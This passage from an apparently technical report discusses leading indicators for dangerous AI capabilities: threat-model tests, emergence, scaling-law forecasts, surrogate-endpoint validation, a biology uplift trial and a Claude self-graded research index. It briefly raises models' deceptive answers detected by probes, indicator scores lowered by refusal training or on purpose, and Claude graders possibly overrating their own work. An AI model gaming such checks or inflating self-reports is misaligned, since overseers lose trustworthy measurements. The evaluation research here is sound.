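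Sarma and colleagues consider AI use inside the laboratory the indicator most relevant to rapid gains, because AI that speeds up AI research could speed up every other capability too. They propose that planners revise their assumptions if, for example, AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research. Laboratories can measure their own AI use continuously, but they may not want competitors or regulators to see the figures, and outsiders' estimates will be much less accurate. The figures also depend heavily on what counts as automation, since a model could write most of a laboratory's code while people still choose every experiment.

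Activations are the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text. A developer can train a small classifier, called a probe, to distinguish between the activations that accompany different kinds of answers, such as honest and deceptive ones, and then run it on every checkpoint. This takes little compute and might reveal a change before it affects behaviour. But the developer needs reliable examples of both kinds of answer. They also usually have to retrain the probe for each new model, so probes are better suited to tracking one training run than to comparing models.

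Incident reports come too late to warn of the harm they describe, but they can reveal dangers that nobody thought to test for. Microsoft uses incident monitoring, along with red-teaming and literature reviews, to decide which risks to track. The break-in at Hugging Face similarly exposed an underestimate that OpenAI's own tests had not. Anyone counting incidents should divide by usage, since reports may double in a month simply because usage did.

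| Indicator | Cost | How often | Main source of noise or error | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute and loss | Almost none | Continuously | Weak link to any particular skill | Long, but vague |
| General capability index | Low to moderate | Every checkpoint | Choice of benchmarks | Months, if the trend holds |
| Component-skill tests | Tens to hundreds of dollars a run | Every checkpoint | Few tasks, variable attempts | Weeks to months |
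| AI use in the laboratory | Low once staff keep records | Continuously | Shifting definitions | Potentially long, for the overall pace |
| Probes on activations | Low after training the probe | Every checkpoint | Poor examples, changes between models | Uncertain |
| Incident reports | Low, apart from investigation | As they happen | Under-reporting, changes in use | None for the first incident |

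The lead times in the table are rough judgements because they depend on how fast the model is improving. It makes sense to schedule tests based on compute and loss, trigger the full evaluation based on skill tests and an index, and use incidents to correct the choice of tests.

### What makes an indicator lead

An indicator has to change at an earlier checkpoint than the target does. Correlation across finished models is not enough to establish this, because two measures can be almost perfectly correlated across those models and still rise in the same week during training, in which case the indicator gives no advance warning.

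The indicator also has to work on intermediate checkpoints. A half-trained model may score zero on an agent test because it cannot yet follow instructions or use the tools, whatever else it has learned. Even multiple-choice tests have this problem. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) reports that some models scored near 0% on four-option questions, where guessing would give 25%, because they did not answer in the required format. It can help to give every checkpoint the same short fine-tuning before the test, or to measure the probability that the model assigns to the right answer.

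The benchmark score needs room to rise, which is the purpose of Microsoft's 70% rule. Some checkpoints also need to score above zero, or the benchmark cannot show progress.

Finally, the test should measure a step that the harmful task requires. If the model fails at that step, the developer can rule out the scenario for now. If it succeeds, it may still fail at another step, so the developer needs to run the full evaluation.

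Many public benchmarks do not meet this last condition. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which rates company policies, quotes a developer admitting that few public benchmarks directly target frontier risks, and that existing ones may need to be repurposed or combined. The developer's list includes TruthfulQA, which tests for false or misleading answers, and BBQ, which tests for bias. A model could be able to help with a weapon whether it did well or badly on either. The developer scored 0% for quantitative thresholds because it had not set one for any risk.

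### From a threat scenario to an automated test

Microsoft starts from risk models that describe a scenario, the people who might carry it out and the technical bottlenecks they face. It uses these bottlenecks to help choose indicators, so that it can rule out some scenarios early.

Suppose a criminal group with little technical skill wants an AI agent to attack a hospital's computer network with ransomware. The group can buy stolen passwords to get in and ready-made software to lock the files. The bottleneck is the step in between, which is getting from an ordinary account on one machine to control of the main servers in a network the group has never seen. The group lacks the skill to do this itself and cannot buy it off the shelf, because every network is different.

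To test it, evaluators write a program that generates 100 simulated networks with different layouts and weaknesses. The agent starts each one with an ordinary account and has to retrieve a file from a protected server, which takes six successive steps. The program records how many steps the agent completes, so no expert has to grade the attempt. If an attempt costs $2, testing a checkpoint on all 100 networks costs $200.

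Evaluators could report the share of networks the agent finishes or the share of attempted steps that succeed. If each of a network's six steps succeeds independently with probability p, the agent finishes the network with probability p⁶.

| Success per step | Networks finished |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6% |
| 60% | 4.7% |
| 70% | 11.8% |
| 80% | 26.2% |
| 90% | 53.1% |

If the critical level is finishing half the networks, the agent reaches it when about 89% of steps succeed. As the step score rises from 50% to 70%, the number of networks finished rises only from about 2 to 12. The step score is also less noisy relative to how much it changes. At 70%, the agent attempts about 294 steps across the 100 networks, which gives a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. A rise from 60% to 70% is nearly four times that, while the corresponding rise in networks finished is only about twice its own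 standard deviation.

An average over steps can mislead if one kind of step is much harder than the rest. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time at five kinds of step and 10% of the time at the sixth averages 81%, but it finishes only 8% of the networks. Evaluators should therefore report each kind of step separately and watch the one with the lowest success rate.

The bottleneck can also change. If other criminals began selling access to the main servers, the group would no longer need the skill that the test measures, and a low score would no longer rule out the attack. Someone therefore has to check the scenario against recent incidents and update the test. Microsoft suggests that developers might record in a model's documentation which essential tasks the model cannot do. This helps readers see which scenarios have been ruled out because of those failures.

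### Do capabilities appear suddenly?

In the hospital example, the number of networks finished stays low and then climbs steeply, although the agent improves steadily at each step. Since 2022, researchers have disputed how many of the apparent jumps in language models' abilities can be explained this way. If most can, choosing a better score will give developers earlier warning. If a model really can acquire a dangerous skill all at once, the indicator may not move until the model already has it.

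In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They argue that nobody could therefore have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. They collected dozens of examples, including an arithmetic test on which GPT-3 models' scores stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² operations. Scores for LaMDA, a Google model family, did not rise sharply until about 10²³.

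Another of their examples is Word in Context, a test of understanding word meanings. GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one example, and its developers suspected that the model's architecture or training objective was the cause. PaLM, a later model, succeeded at about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations without the major architectural changes they had suggested, so the long run of earlier failures was poor evidence that larger models would fail too.

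*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) attributes most such jumps to the choice of metric. Suppose an answer has L tokens and the model gets each one right with probability p. If the test requires every token to be correct, accuracy is roughly pᴸ. The expected number of wrong tokens is L(1 − p), which falls linearly as p rises. For a five-token answer, raising p from 50% to 80% to 95% raises accuracy from 3% to 33% to 77%, while the expected number of wrong tokens falls from 2.5 to 1 to 0.25.

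Small test sets add to the effect. A model with a true accuracy of 0.3% will score zero on a 100-question test about three times in four, and look completely incapable.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they rescored the same answers by the number of wrong tokens, the jump became a smooth improvement. When they kept the strict metric but added more questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, two all-or-nothing metrics accounted for over 92% of the abilities that other researchers had labelled emergent. LaMDA's jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the correct answer.

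Wei and colleagues had already found that, on six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the correct answer improved in small models while accuracy stayed near chance. But they pointed out that this improvement did not let anyone predict when accuracy would rise.

Later work found jumps that changing the metric did not remove. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked checkpoints on two broad knowledge tests, MMLU and C-Eval, and found that accuracy, the probability of the correct choice and the Brier score all began to improve once pre-training loss fell below a certain value. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues report a similar result with a probability-based score on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning. They also object that the outcome people care about may itself be all-or-nothing.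 Knowing that a model got 80% of an attack right is little reassurance to a hospital if the next model can get all of it right.

Some evidence for real jumps comes from much simpler systems. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer, the usual architecture for language models, cannot solve without a minimum number of layers. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary. These results show that real thresholds can exist, but they are weaker evidence about dangerous skills in frontier models, which already have many layers and learn from far more varied data.

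Zhao and colleagues offer an explanation that combines parts of both views. They trained hundreds of small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that could do the longer sums and one that mostly could not. The share of successful models rose gradually with size, but a researcher who trained only one model at each size could see a sudden jump when the result moved from one group to the other.

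The same split appeared in larger models. The researchers reset the last layer of a half-billion-parameter model in 80 different ways, then continued training each version on a mixture containing 10% MMLU questions. One group stayed near 0% accuracy and the other reached at least 25%. The split remained when they measured loss instead. All the models with 1.5 billion parameters learned the format.

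If a few small models fail to acquire a skill, that is only weak evidence that models of that size can't acquire it. If 30% of training runs at a given size acquire the skill, there is about a 34% chance (0.7³) that three runs will all miss it. Developers can rarely afford even three full runs of a frontier model.

*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), a review of the dispute over emergence, includes the view of Lu and colleagues that apparently emergent abilities come from a combination of memory, linguistic knowledge and in-context learning (picking up a task from examples in the prompt). If they are right, a developer could track these three components separately before the combined skill appears, which would make some jumps easier to anticipate.

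*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, discusses whether an ability should still count as emergent if it looks abrupt under a pass-or-fail metric but gradual under a finer one. Without settling that question, a safety team can define the critical level by whether the attack succeeds and set the alert level on the finer score. For jumps that remain, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) usefully suggests checking whether they survive changes of metric, prompt and question subset, and whether the model's internal mechanism changes to match. A developer should run these checks after triggering the full evaluation, because waiting for them would use up the safety buffer.

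### Predicting a capability before it shows

The way to predict a new model's abilities with the least compute is to study existing models. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) uses standard benchmark scores for 77 models from 21 families. Three principal components accounted for about 97% of the variation in scores, and the first alone for nearly 80%. Within each family, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute.

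They then predicted accuracy on a harder task as σ(β·S + α). Here S is the model's position on the three components, β and α are values fitted to the data, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. They fitted the curve to 47 weaker models and tested it on 30 stronger ones. On four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, the apparent jump was a steep but smooth curve, and the curve fitted to the weaker models predicted the stronger models' accuracy much better than compute did. They had also published their fitted curves in advance, and these predicted accuracy well for 20 further models, many of them newer.

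The method also worked for predicting agent performance, although it was tested on few cases. A curve fitted to weaker models accurately predicted how GPT-4 and Claude 2 would perform on one set of agent tasks and how GPT-4 would perform on another. Programming scores weighed heavily in both predictions, which is a reason to include coding tests in an index even when the danger is not a cyberattack. Smaller developers can also use the method, since 12 well-chosen models gave nearly the same predictions as all 47.

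Observational scaling laws still need some models that do slightly better than chance. Snell and colleagues worked on the harder case in which every available model fails. They found that fine-tuning on a task makes the ability appear in weaker models, and that more fine-tuning data makes it appear earlier. Their method has four steps:

1. Take checkpoints that still perform at chance on the task.
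2. Fine-tune each one on different amounts of task data.
3. For each amount of data D, find the pre-training loss E at which performance starts to rise, and fit the curve E(D) = k·(log D)ᵃ + C, where k, a and C are constants.
4. Extend the curve down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt, which gives the loss at which a model should acquire the ability without fine-tuning.

They fitted the curve to checkpoints of a model with 3 billion parameters and tested it on models with 7 and 13 billion. The prediction was within 0.1 nats of the true value on all four benchmarks. For MMLU, they could predict successfully from models trained with 4.3 times less compute. The factor was 3.9 for grade-school mathematics, 2.3 for judging whether sentences are grammatical, and 1.9 for CommonsenseQA.

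Loss falls slowly with scale, so even a small error in loss can correspond to a large difference in model size. In a separate test on difficult programming problems, Snell and colleagues predicted that Llama 2 would start to succeed about 0.15 nats beyond its 70-billion-parameter version, which they estimated would take about 325 billion parameters (range 250 to 500 billion). They could not check the prediction because Meta never released a Llama 2 model that large. At the same rate, an error of 0.1 nats could mean a factor of two or so in model size.

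The warning is also short compared with what safety policies have assumed. Predicting 4.3 times ahead would cover the fourfold interval in Anthropic's early policy but not the sixfold buffer, and predicting 1.9 times ahead would cover neither. Fine-tuning may work less well for agent tasks that combine many skills.

For agents, Pimpale and colleagues compared six ways to forecast the best score available at a given time. Some predicted a benchmark score directly from training compute or release date. The others first predicted a general index from one of these and then converted the index into a benchmark score. The typical errors, in percentage points, were:

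| Intermediate step | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Even the smallest of these errors is large compared with a safety buffer of 15 points. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 8.2 points, one forecast in twenty will be at least 13.5 points too low. The real risk is probably greater, because some test periods lasted only two months and there were few frontier models to test on.

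Pimpale and colleagues then used release dates and Elo ratings to forecast agent scores for January 2026. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks, they expected 54% with a simple scaffold and 87% with the best elicitation. For Cybench, the forecasts were 55% and 66%. The SWE-bench gap reflects the effect of elicitation, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% with their simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best public one. A forecast for an unelicited model can therefore underestimate capability by more than its statistical error, and underestimating is the dangerous mistake. Their method also leaves out gains from letting a model reason for longer before it answers.

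The dates were even more uncertain. The central forecast for matching human experts on RE-Bench was December 2026, but the 95% interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033, which is too wide for a developer to use in deciding when to book evaluators.

The random-seed results are also a reason to forecast the chance that a model acquires the skill separately from how well it will perform if it does. Suppose a new model has a 40% chance of acquiring a skill, and will score 70% if it does and 5% if it doesn't. The average forecast is 31%, which is below an alert level of 45%, but there is a 40% chance that the model will score far above that level. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend predicting both quantities. The chance is still hard to estimate for a frontier model, because nobody trains the same model hundreds of times.

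### How quickly an indicator wears out

ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation, shows how quickly a benchmark's headroom can shrink. People can solve every puzzle in it. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the best score by a frontier model was 0.50% at the March 2026 release. The foundation's later results pages list 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

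The 62.7% comes from the foundation's standard harness, the software that runs a model through the test. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% on another of the foundation's harnesses, which used OpenAI's features for managing the model's working context. By Microsoft's 70% rule, the benchmark still has room to measure improvement on the first harness but not on the second. A developer that changes harness between two readings could mistake the difference for a new capability. It should therefore use the same harness throughout to measure the trend, and use the best available one to check how much the trend understates the model's capability.

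Suppose a developer had set an alert level of 45% and a critical level of 60% on this benchmark, and its own models had followed the same path. The July reading would have been 15 points below the alert level, and the next reading, 41 days later, would have been above the critical level. The March reading would also have given little warning, because a score of 0.50% is too close to the floor to show how near a model is to improving. If the developer had taken readings every six months, scores could have risen from almost zero to past the critical level between two consecutive readings.

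Sarma and colleagues recommend benchmarks with new questions every month, tests generated at the moment of use, and question sets kept under strict access controls. These measures mainly prevent contamination, where test questions or answers get into the training data. They do less to keep models from reaching the maximum score through real improvement, because a model that can solve this month's questions can probably solve next month's if they are equally hard. An Elo rating has no maximum, but as Pimpale and colleagues note, it only measures a model relative to the others in the pool.

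A test stays useful longer if its difficulty can be adjusted. In the hospital example, an agent that succeeds at 90% of steps finishes 53% of networks that need six steps, 28% of those that need twelve and 8% of those that need twenty-four. Evaluators can test every checkpoint on all three lengths from the beginning, so that they already have scores for the longer networks when scores on the short ones approach the maximum.

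## Testing the indicator against the full evaluation

An agent that gets through more steps in the simulated hospital networks is probably better at attacking real ones, but evaluators can't tell how much better without comparing indicator scores with full evaluation results for the same models. From these pairs of results, they can easily calculate the indicator's sensitivity and false-alarm rate. But very few models have reached any critical level, and those are the models on which it is most important to test the indicator.

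### Collecting the cases

Each case is one checkpoint with both an indicator result and a full evaluation result. Evaluators should run the indicator exactly as they will in use, with the same harness, prompts and number of attempts, and run the full evaluation with the best elicitation they have. They can add older models by running the indicator on them now, provided the old full evaluation is still valid. A result from 2024 may reflect the scaffolds of 2024, in which case evaluators have to repeat the full evaluation or leave the model out.

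The choice of cases can make an indicator look much better than it is. In the earlier example of 200 checkpoints, the indicator flagged 19 of the 190 below the critical level, a false-alarm rate of 10%. If evaluators added 200 tiny models that all score near zero, the rate would fall to 19 in 390, or 4.9%, but the indicator would be no better at distinguishing the models that matter. The informative cases are close to the critical level, on both sides of it. Some of these must be models that the indicator did not flag, because evaluators cannot find misses by testing only flagged models. Random audits supply such cases later, but evaluators need some for the first test, before anyone relies on the indicator.

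If there are too few true crossings, evaluators can test the indicator at an easier level that many models have already passed, such as finishing 10% of the networks instead of half, but they then have to assume that the relationship also holds at the critical level. They can also fine-tune weaker models on the dangerous task until they cross the critical level. A fine-tuned model may have learned one narrow skill, so it may score differently on the indicator from a model that became dangerous through ordinary training. Evaluators should report the results for fine-tuned models separately.

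### Fixing the analysis in advance

Before looking at the results, evaluators should write down which indicator they are testing, the alert level, what counts as reaching the critical level, which cases they will include, and how they will handle failed runs and borderline results. Otherwise, an indicator can look good by chance.

Suppose a team tries 20 worthless indicators, each of which flags half of all models at random, on a set of models in which five truly crossed the threshold. Each indicator has a 1 in 32 chance of flagging all five, so there is a 47% chance that at least one of the 20 will. If the team then reports only that indicator, it will claim 100% sensitivity for an indicator that flags models at random. To avoid this, the team can compare the 20 candidates on one set of models and test the best one on another.

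*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work, is a good example of the discipline required. The researchers registered the trial publicly before participants began, and registered the statistical plan before anyone doing the analysis knew which participants had used AI. Staff mixed the samples from both groups before assessing them, and only two coordinators, who took no part in the assessment or analysis, knew who was in which group.

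After the trial ended, they also lowered the amount of virus that counted as success from 10¹¹ to 2 × 10¹⁰ genome copies per millilitre, because the materials they had supplied made the original target too hard. This gives little cause for suspicion, because they did not yet know which group the change would favour. Evaluators don't have that defence if they redefine the critical level after seeing which models the indicator flagged. Graders of the full evaluation should also not know the indicator score, since a grader who expects a model to be dangerous may look harder for evidence that it is.

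### What ten crossings can prove

Suppose the indicator flags all ten of the models that reached the critical level. Its measured sensitivity is 100%, but ten cases are too few to rule out a high miss rate. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent cases is (1 − m)ⁿ. An indicator that misses 26% of dangerous models would therefore still flag all ten about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰), so evaluators can say with 95% confidence only that the miss rate is below about 26%.

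For larger samples, m is close to 3/n, an approximation called the *rule of three*. Setting (1 − m)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − m) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − m) is close to −m when m is small. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons, who were claiming complication rates of zero after series of operations without complications. They give it for samples larger than 30. In smaller samples it overstates the bound, as the table shows.

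| True crossings, none missed | Exact upper bound on miss rate | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

One miss raises the upper bound on the miss rate considerably. The indicator in the earlier example caught nine of ten crossings, so its miss rate could be as high as 39%. Its false-alarm rate is known much more precisely, because 190 checkpoints were below the critical level. Nineteen false alarms among them give a 95% interval of about 6% to 15%. Developers will usually know how much money an indicator wastes on false alarms much more precisely than how often it fails to warn.

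If the miss rate were 26% and four more models crossed the critical level over the next two years, the chance that the indicator would flag all four would be 0.74⁴, or 30%. The real miss rate may be far lower, but ten results without a miss are not enough to show that.

These bounds also assume that the crossings are independent, which isn't true of crossings from the same training run. Checkpoints from one run share their data, their starting weights and most of their training, so an indicator that works on one will probably work on the next. If all ten crossings came from two runs, and the checkpoints within each run always agreed, evaluators would have only two independent cases, and the upper bound on the miss rate would be 78%. A validation report should therefore give the number of independent runs as well as the number of checkpoints.

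### Leaving out a family of models

If evaluators choose an alert level to fit a set of models, it will work well on those models. To learn whether it will work on the next model, they have to test it on models they did not use to choose it, as Ruan and colleagues and Pimpale and colleagues did with their forecasts. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, similarly judges its trend lines by how well they predict data it did not use to fit them.

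It is best to split the checkpoints by family, meaning a group of models with the same architecture, similar data and the same general training method. Evaluators leave out one family, choose the alert level using the others, and check whether that level would have flagged the family they left out. They repeat this for each family. Splitting the checkpoints at random would make the test too easy, because almost every model in the test set would have a close relative in the set used for fitting.

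In the following made-up example, five families reached the critical level at different indicator scores. The evaluators' rule is to set the alert level 10 points below the lowest score at which any family in the fit reached the critical level.

| Family left out | Its score when it crossed | Alert level from the other four | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 31% | Caught |
| B | 58% | 31% | Caught |
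| C | 60% | 31% | Caught |
| D | 64% | 31% | Caught |
| E | 41% | 48% | Missed |

If the evaluators had used all five families to choose the alert level, they would have set it at 31% and caught all five. That wouldn't have shown whether the level works for new families, because their rule always picks a level that catches every family used to choose it. Leaving out family E shows what would have happened if they had set the level before E existed: they would have missed E. With one miss in five families, the miss rate for new families could be as high as 66%.

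The average also matters less than the reason for the miss. Suppose family E had much more reinforcement learning on long tasks than the rest, and its agents had learned to recover from their own mistakes. They could finish long attacks despite a mediocre score on short exercises. The indicator would probably miss the next family trained this way too, and results from the other four families would be weak evidence about it.

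### Why correlation is not enough

The indicator could correlate perfectly with the full evaluation's results within each of these families and still miss family E. Correlation shows that two measures move together under the conditions observed, but a developer needs to know whether they will still do so after the training method changes.

Doctors have faced the same problem for decades with *surrogate endpoints*, quicker measurements that researchers use in place of the outcome patients care about. For example, a trial of a blood-pressure drug may measure blood pressure after three months instead of counting strokes over ten years. The best-known failure of a surrogate endpoint concerns heart rhythm.

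A heart attack often damages the heart's muscle and electrical system, and the damaged heart may produce extra beats. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains why a drug that suppressed these beats was expected to save lives. The beats can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that kills within minutes. Flecainide and a similar drug, encainide, did suppress the extra beats.

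The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in 1987, checked whether patients on the drugs lived longer. It enrolled 1,498 people who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and whose hearts produced at least six extra beats an hour. Researchers assigned 755 of them to one of the two drugs and 743 to a placebo. An interim analysis in 1989 showed more deaths among the patients on the drugs, and the researchers stopped giving the drugs. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* reports that, over an average of ten months, the risk of death on the drugs was 2.5 times the risk on placebo, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 4.5.

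By the trial's final report in 1991, 63 of the 755 patients on a drug had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). The difference is about one additional death for every 21 patients treated. Arrhythmia, the cause of death the drugs were supposed to prevent, killed 43 patients on a drug and 16 on placebo.

*Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* notes that these deaths occurred even though the drugs had suppressed the surrogate, extra heartbeats, and that a follow-up trial of a third drug also stopped early because more patients died. Earlier safety data had linked flecainide to dangerous rhythms, particularly in people with heart disease. Extra beats were a sign of a damaged heart, and suppressing them did not repair the damage. The drug also added a danger that the count of extra beats could not show.

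In the AI case, the training method is like the drug, the indicator is like the count of extra beats, and the full evaluation is like the count of deaths. If a developer trains a model to decline short hacking exercises, its indicator score falls, but the model may be as capable as before once someone gets around the refusals. The indicator can fail this way without anyone intending it, though a developer could also lower the score deliberately, or training could produce some other way of lowering it.

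*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* reports that some doctors extended the trial's result from recent heart-attack patients to many other kinds of heart disease without direct evidence. The result of a validation study likewise applies only to the training methods it tested. Whether the indicator passed or failed, it may perform differently under other methods.

### Prentice's criterion and its counterpart

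In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a formal test of whether a surrogate is good enough. *Informed decision‐making* quotes him as saying that a surrogate should "yield unambiguous information about differential treatment effects on the true endpoint". If researchers find in a trial that the treatment has no effect on the surrogate, they should be able to conclude that it has no effect on the real outcome either.

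His main condition is that the surrogate captures everything about the treatment that matters for the outcome. In symbols:

λ(t | S, Z) = λ(t | S)

Here λ is the hazard, the rate at which patients who have survived to time t die at that moment. S is the history of the surrogate up to then, and Z is the treatment a patient received. The equation means that once you know the surrogate, also knowing the treatment doesn't help you predict the risk of death. The heart drugs fail this test badly. Of two patients with equally few extra beats, the one on flecainide was at greater risk of death. Prentice also required the surrogate to predict the outcome, since a meaningless number could otherwise satisfy the equation whenever the treatment had no effect.

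The counterpart for AI replaces the death rate with the probability that a full evaluation finds the model at or above the critical level:

P(T = 1 | S, Z) = P(T = 1 | S)

T is 1 if the model has reached the critical level and 0 otherwise, S is the indicator's value, and Z is the training method. Once evaluators know S, also knowing Z should not help them predict the result of the full evaluation.

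To test this, evaluators can adapt the statistical models that *Assessing correlates of protection in vaccine trials* describes for yes-or-no outcomes. They fit

ln(P/(1 − P)) = μ + γS + βZ

where P is the probability that T is 1, and Z is 0 for the old training method and 1 for the new one. If β is zero, the training method adds nothing. Suppose that among models scoring 50% on the indicator, 10% of those trained the old way have reached the critical level, against 40% of those trained the new way. The odds are 1 to 9 and 2 to 3, so the new method multiplies the odds by six, and β is ln 6, about 1.79. If γ is 0.12 per percentage point, the new method is worth about 15 points of indicator score. A new-style model at 50% is as likely to be dangerous as an old-style model at 65%. The same alert level can't provide the same protection for both.

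Statisticians have criticised the criterion as too strict. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls it a very high and probably unrealistic standard, and *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* describes it as conceptually important but of limited use in practice. Almost any change in training will affect something the indicator does not measure, so an exact zero is unlikely.

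In practice the criterion can also be too lenient. Researchers commonly pass a surrogate if the treatment effect is no longer statistically significant after they adjust for the surrogate, which is the last of the four conditions in *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression*. A study with few cases rarely finds a significant effect, so a surrogate passes more easily when the study is weak. Suppose evaluators have 50 models from each of two training methods, all with similar indicator scores, and five in each group have reached the critical level. The observed rates are identical, but the 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.27 to 3.7, so the odds of reaching the critical level at the same score could still be nearly four times as high for one method as for the other. Evaluators should report that interval and ask whether they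 could tolerate the worst value in it.

A later method, described in the CONSORT-Surrogate guidance, requires that a treatment affect the real outcome only if it also affects the surrogate. For an AI indicator, this means that no training method can take a model past the critical level without moving the indicator. The reverse error, in which a method raises the indicator without adding danger, is less serious because it only adds the cost of unnecessary full evaluations. Another later approach, called meta-analytic, pools many trials and compares each treatment's effect on the surrogate with its effect on the outcome. A developer could do the same over many training runs by recording how much each change of method changed both the indicator and the full evaluation's result. However, that takes more runs with full evaluations than most developers have.

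### Virology questions and laboratory work

The Virology Capabilities Test is a natural candidate for an indicator of biological risk. Virology experts wrote and reviewed its 279 questions, which cover laboratory methods and troubleshooting experiments. A model can answer them in one automated run. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses only the 107 questions that do not need an image, and states that the test measures knowledge relevant to risk, not the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish.

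Hong and colleagues cite evidence that frontier models outperform experts on tests of this kind, including benchmarks of biological knowledge, protocol development and troubleshooting. They ran their trial to see whether this performance translates into help for a beginner in a laboratory.

The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them all four hours of training in using AI. They then randomly assigned 77 to work with AI and the internet, and 76 with the internet alone. Participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instruction or protocols, and had to find the right materials in an inventory that also contained irrelevant ones. The AI group could use the latest models from Anthropic, Google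 DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). If a developer had used the question test as its indicator and this trial as its full evaluation, the indicator would have raised a false alarm.

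However, the questions test what a model can tell an expert who knows what to ask, while the trial tests what a beginner can do with the model's help. The beginner also has to notice wrong answers and handle cells without contaminating them. The models often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task, and participants with AI requested the correct materials no more often than those without it. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. During the trial, people using AI came to think it less helpful, while people without it became more confident that it would have helped them.

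A high score on the questions therefore does not establish that a novice could succeed. The trial also doesn't rule out that AI helped, because very few people in either group finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, they estimate that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to roughly 12%. The 95% interval for the ratio of success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. At the top of that range, AI would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 17%.

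The finer results point to a modest benefit. With AI, 68.8% of participants succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% without it, and they did so about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the tasks into 22 steps, a larger share of the AI group had completed 21 of them. A statistical model that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues added this pooled analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison. But it fits the hospital example, in which the step score moved well before the number of completed attacks did.

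The trial may also underestimate what a determined person could achieve. Participants could not study at home, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to the model. But participants who used AI more heavily were not detectably more successful at growing cells, which makes it less likely that more use alone would have changed the result. The models date from the summer of 2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as an estimate of the worst-case risk. If a developer's 2026 model scores high on the virology questions, the trial is a reason to follow up that score with a better-powered test of the same kind.

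### How much of the work Claude leads, and how fast progress is

Anthropic's attempts to measure AI's role in its own research provide a second comparison. In September 2026 the company published an index of how much of its AI research and development is done by its Claude models. The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from level 0 (no AI involvement) to level 5 (no human involvement). At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, where AI "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the share of work at level 4 rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August, and that more than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above.

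The index takes fairly little human work because Claude does most of the measuring. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains that Anthropic extracted about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and separate Claude graders assigned the levels. If Claude tends to overrate its own contribution, the index will be too high, and it may rise when a new version of Claude gives higher ratings for the same work.

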